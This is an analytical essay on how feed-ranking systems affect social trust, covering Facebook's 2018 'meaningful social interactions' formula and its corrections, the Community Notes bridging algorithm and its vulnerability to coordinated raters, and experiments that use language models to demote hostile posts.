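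Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies. This seems sensible for job training, which different places run in similar ways. It would be harder for ranking systems, since Sigerson and colleagues' experts generally thought that a surrogate learned from one type of change, such as notifications, can be badly wrong about another. They concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. A platform could still use surrogates to discard unpromising ideas, provided it followed a few of the rest for a year or more and asked people about trust at the end.

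### Comparing users with non-users

A company that has already launched its product to everyone can't randomize who gets it. IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard published in 2020 by the engineering association IEEE, offers another way to check the product's effects. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, who helped write the standard, describe its cycle of five activities in *IEEE 7010* (2020). A company first works out whom its system might affect, including people who don't use it, and talks to them. It then chooses wellbeing indicators, collects data before and after people start using the system, uses the results to improve it, and repeats the process.

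The standard's indicators cover areas such as community, government and psychological wellbeing. Some were designed for whole countries and may not suit a product with a few thousand users. Companies can adapt them, but then they can't compare their results directly with national figures.

The standard also calls for data on a population that is statistically similar to the people affected. Stray interprets this as a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among users with the change among non-users. Suppose the share of users who trust most people rises from 40% to 43%, while among similar non-users it rises from 38% to 40%. The users' share rose by 3 points but would probably have risen by 2 anyway, so the estimated effect is 1 point.

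That estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. People choose whether to use a product, and those who avoid a popular one may be unusual in ways that also affect their trust. The product can also affect non-users. If an app makes its users ruder to their neighbors, neighbors who don't use it may become less trusting, and the comparison will understate the harm. With a separate sample for each of the four figures, detecting a one-point effect takes about 67,200 people per sample, or nearly 270,000 in total, which is four times as many as a randomized test needs.

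Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that changes in wellbeing are hard to attribute to one product, but they argue that companies should improve the assessment instead of giving up on it. Their case would be stronger with examples, but in 2020 neither they nor Stray could cite a published case of a company using the standard.

### How much has technology moved trust?

This effort would be easier to justify with good evidence that changes to technology can affect trust. Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy (2026) studied 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024 for *Internet use, social media, and wellbeing*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. In a simple comparison, people who spent more time online were no more or less happy than others. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the internet on happiness from the effect of happiness on internet use.

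Ozkok and colleagues estimated how time online affects wellbeing by using regional download speeds as what economists call an instrument. Faster connections lead people to spend more time online, and a person's mood doesn't determine the speed of the local network. If speed affects wellbeing only through time online, researchers can estimate the effect from the part of internet use that speed explains. They estimate that each extra hour a day online lowers wellbeing by about 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is strongly negative for Gen Z, near zero for Gen X and slightly positive for baby boomers.

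That condition is hard to meet. Faster internet might also change the local job market or close the shops where people used to meet. Speeds rose everywhere over a period that included the pandemic, and the chapter's main results are adjusted for country but not year, so some of the estimated effect may reflect other changes over those years.

The estimate is also about wellbeing, not trust. Because it holds trust and social contact constant, it largely leaves out any harm the internet does by reducing them. The chapter separately reports that trust in people fell between 2016–19 and 2020–24 in every age group, for both sexes and in both halves of Europe, most steeply among Gen Z. These before-and-after figures can't show how much of the decline was due to the internet.

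The chapter reports that internet use is associated with higher wellbeing when social media is uncommon among people of the same age, gender and country, and with lower wellbeing when it is widespread. This is a reason to take spillovers seriously. If the effect on one person depends on what others do, changing one person's feed may reveal little about the effect of changing everyone's.

Earlier Facebook experiments have the advantage of random assignment. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) that these people became slightly happier and less polarized on political issues, but also knew less about the news. Before the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran larger experiments. Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram had almost no effect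 on polarization or on whether people considered the election legitimate, the closest of these outcomes to institutional trust. Three months with a chronological feed changed what people saw but didn't significantly change polarization. Later experiments have made a more targeted change, re-ranking feeds to reduce hostility.

These experiments don't prove that platforms have no effect on trust. They lasted weeks or months, the participants' friends mostly kept their usual feeds, and the main questions were about politics, not strangers. But if leaving a platform for six weeks barely changes such attitudes, a new weight in its ranking formula will probably change trust by much less than a point in the same time. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a point would take 3.36 million answers per arm. According to Sigerson and colleagues, large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so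 they could survey that many people for at most a tiny fraction of their experiments.

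## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" goal

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking its News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open the app, to produce more of what it called "meaningful social interactions". It said this would be good for people's wellbeing. The case is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress and the press a large collection of internal documents in 2021. People interacted more after the change, but Facebook's researchers found that the new ranking also favored angry and divisive posts. The company took more than two years to make the main corrections.

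In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee explains that many of the documents are posts and comments from Facebook's internal discussion site, often by people who had no part in the decisions. The released copies leave out names and job titles, so it is hard to tell who knew what. Research notes and records of launched changes are better evidence than staff opinions.

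### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find "relevant content" (Fortune, 2018) to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He presented this as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Ginsberg and Burke (2017), who both worked in research at Facebook, had set out the scientific case a month earlier in *Hard Questions*. They distinguished active use, such as messaging friends and commenting on their posts, from passive scrolling. In one experiment, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. Facebook's study with Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported improvements in social support, depression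 and loneliness. The improvements were larger when they talked with close friends, and simply broadcasting updates to everyone didn't help.

The company had another, less publicized reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. Original posts, such as someone writing about their dog's death, had been declining for years. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. An internal training video gave both reasons, an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

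Having a business reason doesn't make Facebook's wellbeing reason insincere. The company had already accepted a drop in time spent on the site. According to a transcript that Stray quotes, it told investors that changes to video recommendations and other quality changes had cut that time by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in late 2017. At launch, Facebook also had both reasons to seek more comments, so nobody had to decide which reason would take priority if they conflicted.

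### Setting the weights

The News Feed team adopted the goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to work out how to measure it. To do this, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz based on the leaked documents. The main finding was that whom people interacted with mattered more than the kind of interaction. Many people also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw resharing as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

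The team also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. This is a sensible way to learn what keeps people posting, which was the business problem, but it doesn't show what makes them less lonely.

The resulting weights for the first half of 2018 were:

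| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Messages and reshares also counted as significant if they included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for an event RSVP and 5 for a reply to an invite, so the two news organizations may have seen different versions of the formula.

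These weights fit poorly with the survey's main finding. A long comment added 30 times as many points as a like from the same person. If interactions between friends counted in full, a friend's comment added only about three times as many points as a stranger's. The type of interaction therefore affected the score far more than the relationship did.

Facebook described the measure differently to investors. On an earnings call that Stray quotes, the company talked about a panel of thousands of people who reported the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere. The panel could have been a useful check on the points, but in 2020 Stray found no public account of whether the panel's answers improved.

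### A family photo and a quarrel

Suppose someone posts a family photo that gets 40 likes and three long comments, all from close friends. Another post starts a quarrel in which strangers write 30 long comments to one another. If close friends' interactions count in full, since the reported weights include no multiplier for them, the scores are:

family photo = (40 × 1) + (3 × 30) = 130

quarrel = 30 × 30 × 0.3 = 270

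The quarrel scores twice as much as the photo. The photo would score higher only if the multiplier for close friends were above about 2.1, or if Facebook cut the multiplier for strangers from 0.3 to 0.1, which would lower the quarrel's score to 90. The formula also doesn't account for the content of comments, so a paragraph of abuse adds as much to the score as a paragraph of congratulations.

These totals count interactions that have already happened. To rank a post for a particular person, the program has to predict what that person will do, and even a small chance of a long comment can raise the post's score considerably. With these weights, a post with a 2% chance of drawing a long comment gains 0.6 points (0.02 × 30), as many as a post gains from a 60% chance of a like.

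### More interactions, worse feeds

The change worked by Facebook's usual measures. According to a November 2019 research note quoted by Metz, it was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018. Likes and comments between users, revenue, and the number of daily users all rose. Hagey and Horwitz describe a more modest gain, with comments falling more slowly and a mostly positive effect on daily users. They also report that time on the platform fell, whereas Metz reports that time in the News Feed rose. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook.

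The benefits varied by country and faded over time. In April 2018, Facebook found that the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was giving more weight to video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for meaningful interactions no longer led people to open the app more often. In these notes, Facebook judged a wellbeing measure almost entirely by whether it helped the company grow.

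One memo found that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said that their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how many, so we can't tell from these surveys whether the typical user was worse off.

Publishers soon complained. In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November, a Facebook researcher checked and found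 that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.

The new ranking could have rewarded anger even though the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic over the same period and ABC News lost only 12%. Facebook was showing fewer posts from publishers overall, so a publisher could lose traffic and still find that its angriest posts did best. That gives editors a reason to change what they publish.

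Political parties noticed the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties that run negative campaigns may prefer to blame the algorithm. Still, parties in several countries independently described the incentive the weights would create.

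### Downstream predictions

Part of the problem came from a component called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions). Suppose Ana shares a news story. To determine whether to show it to her friend Ben, the program predicts both how Ben will react and how many comments and shares the story would collect as it passed down a chain of reshares. Ben may then see the story near the top of his feed largely because people he has never met would argue about it.

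Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Early tests showed that weakening the downstream component for posts about politics and health reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

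Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The team was trying to fix a flaw in the MSI metric, but a successful fix would probably lower MSI, because some of the interactions it counted came from posts the team wanted to demote.

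Another document suggests that Facebook had come to treat MSI, which it introduced as a measure of wellbeing, as a measure of growth. In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, staff planned a month-long test in countries at risk of violence. They would slow down fast-moving reshares for one group of users, demote deep reshares for another, and drop the downstream component for a third group. They would judge the results partly on inflammatory content and misinformation, and partly on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions", where a session is one visit to the app.

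### The angry reaction

Facebook was slightly quicker to change individual weights. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace the history of the angry emoji for the Washington Post. In 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes, on the theory that choosing one took more effort than a like and showed a stronger response. Zuckerberg encouraged users to click the angry emoji to show that they disliked something, although a click would lead Facebook to show similar posts more often.

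Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four points in 2018. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, low-quality news and toxic political posts. Staff proposed reducing the weight of the angry reaction, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute because it was reluctant to value some emotions less than others. In 2020, Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Metz reports that staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly.

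Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. Facebook could have made this correction a year earlier with the same benefit.

The Cato Institute objects that the angry emoji had little influence, because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. Totals in a 2020 document support this. In a typical week, users clicked like 63 billion times, love 11 billion times and angry 429 million times. At the original weights, angry clicks would have made up less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. But ranking depends on which posts receive the points, so if angry clicks cluster on misinformation, they can push it up the feed despite their small share of the total.

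The change also left most of the formula unchanged. In the earlier example, all of the quarrel's 270 points come from comments, so the post would get the same score with the angry reaction weighted at zero.

Facebook made other fixes around the same time. In 2020, it stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a single full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people had posted such comments to push posts up the feed. Facebook also demoted posts that looked harmful by cutting their scores, but this didn't work on posts with extremely high scores. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that a few scored as high as a billion. Halving that score still left a post with 500 million points, so it stayed at the top.

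### Facebook's reply

Facebook's main public reply was that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", because partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from 2021, adds that polarization had fallen in some countries with high social media use, and that misinformation also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank anything. The company said that research had driven the 2018 change and that it had refined the metric over time, as it does with all its ranking metrics.

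The reply is probably right about polarization in general, and the chronological-feed experiment around the 2020 election supports it. But the researchers in the leaked documents mostly made a narrower claim, that the ranking made posts on Facebook angrier and gave publishers and political parties a reason to be more negative. That could be true even if the country would have been just as divided without the ranking.

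Facebook (2021) also told US senators that it doesn't judge its employees' work by any single metric, and that it wouldn't consider a change successful if it increased both engagement and problematic content. The 2018 change appears to have increased both, and Facebook kept it while adjusting the details.

### Posts that are "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook tried a more direct approach. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that it asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to choose "bad" for posts that had reached a lot of people. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and used it to lower the feed ranking of posts that users were likely to call "bad".

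In early tests, the model reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that the results were good except for this drop, which "motivated us to try a different approach". Its second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first but didn't reduce how often they opened the app or how long they spent on it.

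This question is closer to community wellbeing than anything in the 2018 formula, because it concerns a post's effect on the world rather than the viewer's response to it. But supporters of rival parties may give opposite answers about the same post, so a model trained on the average answer would partly reflect which side had more respondents. A post that most people call bad for the world might also be an accurate report of something terrible.

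The drop in visits might not have lasted, either, since Facebook's long test of its clickbait demotions gave opposite results after one month and after two years. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, but the team said it weakened the model because visits dropped.

### Where the failure came from

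Facebook's theory of wellbeing was weak even before the company turned it into a points formula. The Michigan experiment measured students' mood on a single day, and people in the Carnegie Mellon study may have written to their friends more because they were already feeling better. Ginsberg and Burke also mention a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, yet the formula gave a point for every like. Dividing use into active and passive also counts a furious argument as healthy, just like a message to a sick friend. *Mindsets Matter*, which Burke later co-wrote with Ernala and other colleagues, describes the research on time spent and wellbeing as unresolved.

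Even if the theory was correct, Facebook needed a better proxy. The evidence was strongest for one-to-one contact with close friends, but a large number of comments from strangers could count for more. In one set of experiments that Merrill and Oremus describe, Facebook showed some people's posts more often to randomly chosen friends, then checked whether each pair kept communicating after the experiment ended. This came closer to measuring a relationship than counting comments, which are only reactions to a post.

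Ranking may also change what a friendship on the site means, which a count of interactions would not measure. In a 2018 presentation, published by Gizmodo, an employee argued that ranking leaves almost no downside to adding friends you don't care about, because their posts will be hidden. According to the employee, "friend" then stops meaning someone you care about, and people share fewer personal things. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

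Facebook's formula ranked a quarrel above a family photo even when nobody was trying to exploit it. Publishers and political parties didn't create this flaw, but they made its effects worse by adapting to the formula. Their adaptation explains why the damage could grow over time, as a party whose posts were once half positive learned to post mostly attacks. Better weights would have reduced the reward for doing this, though people would still have looked for whatever scored highest.

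The business goal mostly explains why the flaws lasted. It also influenced the original weights, through the experiments on what keeps people posting, but its clearest effect was on the corrections. Facebook limited the downstream fix and weakened the "bad for the world" model when doing otherwise would have reduced activity. The business goal didn't cause every delay, since the 2019 decision on the angry reaction was about treating emotions equally. A company with no interest in growth could still have launched the same formula if it had started from the same theory, but it would have had less reason to keep the formula while its own researchers were warning about it.

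These documents don't show how much each cause contributed. Finding out would require experiments with different weights and a separate measure of wellbeing, such as a loneliness scale, and Facebook hasn't published any. Without a separate measure, the main evidence that the points system worked was a rise in the points themselves.

### Ranking goals in 2026

Meta no longer presents meaningful social interactions as the main aim of the feed. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the ranking predicts which posts from friends, groups and pages a person will find "most valuable and relevant". Zuckerberg said in 2018 that he was replacing relevance as the goal. The predictions Meta describes include whether someone will scroll past a post, open it in full screen or click "Show more".

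Users also have more direct control than they did in 2018. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that since October they have been able to add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot. This may help people who use it, but it selects topics, so someone who asks for more local news could still get the local stories that start the most arguments.

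Meta still uses parts of the 2018 system. Its undated list of ranking predictions, which was still online in March 2026, includes more than the original formula did. Its models predict whether a person would call a post "worth your time" in a survey, and a predicted angry reaction now moves a post down. But the predictions Meta uses most often still include how many more comments a post will get if the viewer comments on it or shares it. They also include how likely the viewer is to "meaningfully interact" with a post. Meta defines this as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing and spending time viewing the post, so passive viewing, which the 2018 change was supposed to discourage, can count as a meaningful interaction.

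## Ranking feeds for agreement across divides and less hostility

Facebook's 2018 formula gave a long comment the same points whether it congratulated someone or insulted them. Researchers and platforms have tried two alternatives. One rewards posts that people on opposite sides both approve of. The other uses a language model to score each post for hostility and moves the most hostile ones down the feed. Both aim to improve relations between groups, so they are closer to social trust than comment counts are. But most of the experiments measured how warmly people feel toward political opponents, and only one large experiment asked participants whether most people can be trusted.

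### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking orders content by approval from people who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) gives an example with two political parties, in which the post that both parties like goes to the top of the feed and the most divisive post goes to the bottom. The name recalls bridging ties, which are relationships across social lines, but two people can like the same post without ever meeting.

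The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) began testing in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. X infers who usually disagrees by looking at how people rated earlier notes, without asking about their politics. It does this with matrix factorization, a method that film recommenders use to predict how much someone will like a film.

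### The Community Notes algorithm

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the version they developed at Twitter. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The program predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is a baseline shared by every rating. The rater intercept is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, represent viewpoint, and the sign of the rater's factor separates raters into two camps. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the rater's leniency and both viewpoints.

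The program looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. It then publishes notes with an intercept of at least 0.40, labels those at -0.08 or below "not helpful", and keeps the rest pending until it has more ratings.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (an intercept of 0), and the camps are left (factor +1) and right (factor -1). Two notes have 100 ratings each:

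| | Left raters | Right raters | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 say helpful | 0 of 20 say helpful | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 say helpful | 35 of 50 say helpful | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 for left raters and 0 for right raters. An intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5 achieve this, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 - 0.5 = 0. Note B needs no factor because both camps rate it the same, and an intercept of 0.5 gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A simple average would rank note A higher, but the algorithm publishes note B and would leave note A unpublished even if another thousand left raters rated it highly.

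This example leaves out a penalty that matters when only one side has rated a note. The program penalizes large values, by 0.15 times the square of an intercept but only 0.03 times the square of a factor. Suppose 80 left raters call a note helpful and nobody on the right has rated it. Their ratings are 0.8 above the mean, which the program could attribute to the note's quality (the intercept) or its politics (the factor). Putting all 0.8 into the intercept gives a penalty of 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096. The split with the smallest penalty, 0.016, puts about 0.13 into the intercept and 0.67 into the factor. The note's intercept therefore stays far below 0.40 until someone on the right rates it too.

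The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the current version treats every note as if it had about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose intercept would eventually settle at 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40 (0.5 × 36/45). *Needs More Ratings* found that 33.7% of the 529,847 notes that met every other condition in X's core model would pass with more ratings of the same quality. Many notes therefore go unpublished because too few people have rated them, not because the camps disagree. The system now covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X recalculates the scores every hour.

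X still gives each rater and each note a single factor, to avoid fitting noise, though *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X expects to add more. In 2022, a second factor barely improved the predictions. But one factor can describe only one divide. If people split differently over a war than over taxes, a note could satisfy both sides of the tax divide while one side of the war divide rejects it.

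### Effects on readers

In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users potentially misleading posts, some with a note and some without. People who saw a note that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim. In an earlier survey wave, the reduction was 41%, compared with 22% for a rule that simply required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. But the team had used that wave to choose among algorithms, and the top performer in such a comparison usually benefits partly from luck, so 26% is the better estimate.

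The bridging algorithm's advantage over simpler methods was largest among Republicans, where such an algorithm should help most. They found its chosen notes about 10 percentage points more helpful, compared with about 3 points for Democrats. Still, only about half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful, compared with nearly 80% of Democrats. In a separate randomized test during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts the notes were attached to.

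None of this measured trust. The outcomes were belief in a claim, opinions of a note and sharing.

### Agreement is not truth

Requiring agreement from both camps can let through a false note that both accept, or block a true one that either rejects. The 2022 survey only partly addresses the risk of approving false notes, because Wojcik and colleagues counted a note as informative if it made readers less likely to agree with the post, and a persuasive but wrong note would also do that. The requirement should still catch many bad notes, since people are quick to find errors in claims they dislike.

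The second worry is more serious in practice. If note A in the example accurately corrects an election rumor that most people on the right believe, the algorithm can't distinguish it from a partisan jab, because its only input is the ratings. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the system missed the vast majority of false claims about the US midterms, including some that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted.

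Wojcik and colleagues accepted this kind of failure from the start, setting the penalties high because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one. That is a reasonable choice for a company worried about its reputation, but it means readers cannot judge whether a post is true from the absence of a note. The argument for the approach is that it can reach people who might dismiss an official correction, as DiResta (2026) describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, while also warning that consensus has its limits. A correction that only one side accepts may be true and still fail to persuade the people who believed the rumor.

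### Coordinated raters

*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the method some theoretical support. It shows that, with enough notes and raters, the model recovers each note's true intercept if contributors report what they actually think. That assumption fails for people who want to manipulate the system.

The model assigns raters to camps using only their past ratings, so an account can join a camp by voting like its members for a while. In the example, all 20 raters on the right reject note A. If five accounts with a right-leaning record call it helpful, the right's average rises from 0 to 0.2 (5 of 25), the note's intercept rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and X publishes it. The penalties would slightly raise the number of accounts needed, but it would still be far smaller than the 80 sincere supporters on the left, whose votes had not been enough to get the note published.

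Blocking a note is easier because one camp can do it alone, without its raters hiding which side they are on. If 21 more raters on the right called note B unhelpful, its intercept would fall just below 0.40. A bridging system gives each side something close to a veto, which an organized group can use to keep corrections off its allies' posts.

X's original defenses ignored people who had rated fewer than 10 notes. They then dropped raters whose early votes matched a note's provisional label less than 66% of the time, and note writers whose notes had done badly. The last two filters together removed roughly half of all raters. They make it harder to vote at random or always against one side, but they also remove some honest dissenters and give everyone a reason to guess the consensus. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists newer measures, including a search for groups of accounts that rate together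 and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings.

X publishes the code and ratings data, so outsiders can look for manipulation, but attackers can also use them to test a plan before trying it. The threat is real. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, investigated a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes and links to the investigation in its *AI Community Notes tracker*.

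### Notes written by AI

The biggest recent change is that X now lets outside developers connect AI programs that propose notes. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. A program gains admission only if its recent notes pass checks for problems such as broken links and harassing text. It may then submit more notes as more of them succeed. Human raters still decide which notes X displays, through the same bridging algorithm. The team's June 2026 evaluation found that AI notes added to human contributions.

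Indicator has reported that eight AI bots write half of X's Community Notes. According to DiResta, who built her own note writer, X runs the six that dominate. The company therefore designs the scoring, sets the quotas and writes a large share of the notes, which leaves the volunteer raters as the main independent part of the system. A third of the otherwise eligible notes in *Needs More Ratings* were already short of ratings. Because raters have limited time, a large number of AI notes could leave human ones waiting longer. Miller and colleagues use models to filter out weak notes before they reach raters.

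The quota also rewards a program for choosing easy posts. A program that corrects a mislabeled flood video will succeed more often than one that addresses a claim about stolen votes. Community Notes could therefore publish far more notes and still do little about the most divisive rumors.

X has also tried to reach people after they have seen a post. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, Musk announced in July that X would message users about notes, though the platform already appeared to do this.

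### Scoring posts for hostility

Bridging scores need ratings from both sides, and most posts in a feed never get them. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proposed scoring the text of posts instead. A societal objective function turns a social science measure into a score that a ranking program can use. Researchers choose a previously tested measure and write instructions for human raters. They then give a language model similar instructions, check that its scores agree with the human ones, and use those scores to re-rank a feed.

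Jia and colleagues used a scale of anti-democratic attitudes with eight parts:

- hostility toward the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- approval of violence for partisan ends
- willingness to back candidates who act undemocratically
- resistance to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- avoidance of people from the other party
- biased judgment of politicized facts

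The model scores how strongly a post promotes each attitude and adds up the scores. Social distrust is one of these attitudes, but the model measures it only in posts, so a feed with fewer distrustful posts doesn't necessarily have more trusting readers.

In the first of three studies, 1,380 Democrats and Republicans read a prepared feed whose posts people had scored by hand. Moving the worst posts down reduced participants' animosity toward the other party by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with ranking by engagement. In the second study, scores from the language model GPT-4 correlated at 0.75 with the human scores. In the third, with 558 participants, a feed ranked by GPT-4's scores had the same effect as the hand-scored one. This is good evidence that the model could replace human raters. But participants saw one artificial feed and answered questions about it, and the studies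 measured animosity rather than trust.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied the method to people's own feeds on X. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model gave each political post one point for each of the eight attitudes it expressed. Posts with at least four points counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed.

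After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others, while two control groups kept their normal feeds. The day after the experiment ended, everyone rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people with fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people with more were 2.48 degrees colder (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of rising hostility in the United States, which sounds large mainly because hostility rises by less than a degree a year.

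One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23% more, yet the two effects were about the same size. Adding a few hostile posts may matter more than removing many familiar ones, especially since the added posts came from the participant's own side. But the intervals around these estimates are so wide that one true effect could be several times as large as the other.

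Participants whose feeds had fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling, but not in the survey afterward. Changing the feeds had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The study's main limits are its short duration and its sample, which included only partisans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Piccardi and colleagues report effects on warmth, emotions and use of the platform, but none on trust.

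*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024) focused slightly more on trust. As its title reports, putting constructive and curious comments first raised perceived trustworthiness. But this was an impression from one comment section, which is far from expecting strangers in general to behave decently.

### What users say they want

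A platform could avoid choosing a political scale by asking users which posts they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

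The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them. They slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. The algorithm was picking political posts that people reacted to but wouldn't have asked for. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests one reason. Democrats reply to posts that conflict with their values, and the algorithm may treat those replies as a sign of interest and show them more such posts. The paper says this explanation still needs a causal test.

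Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers' feelings about the two parties didn't differ significantly from those produced by the engagement feed.

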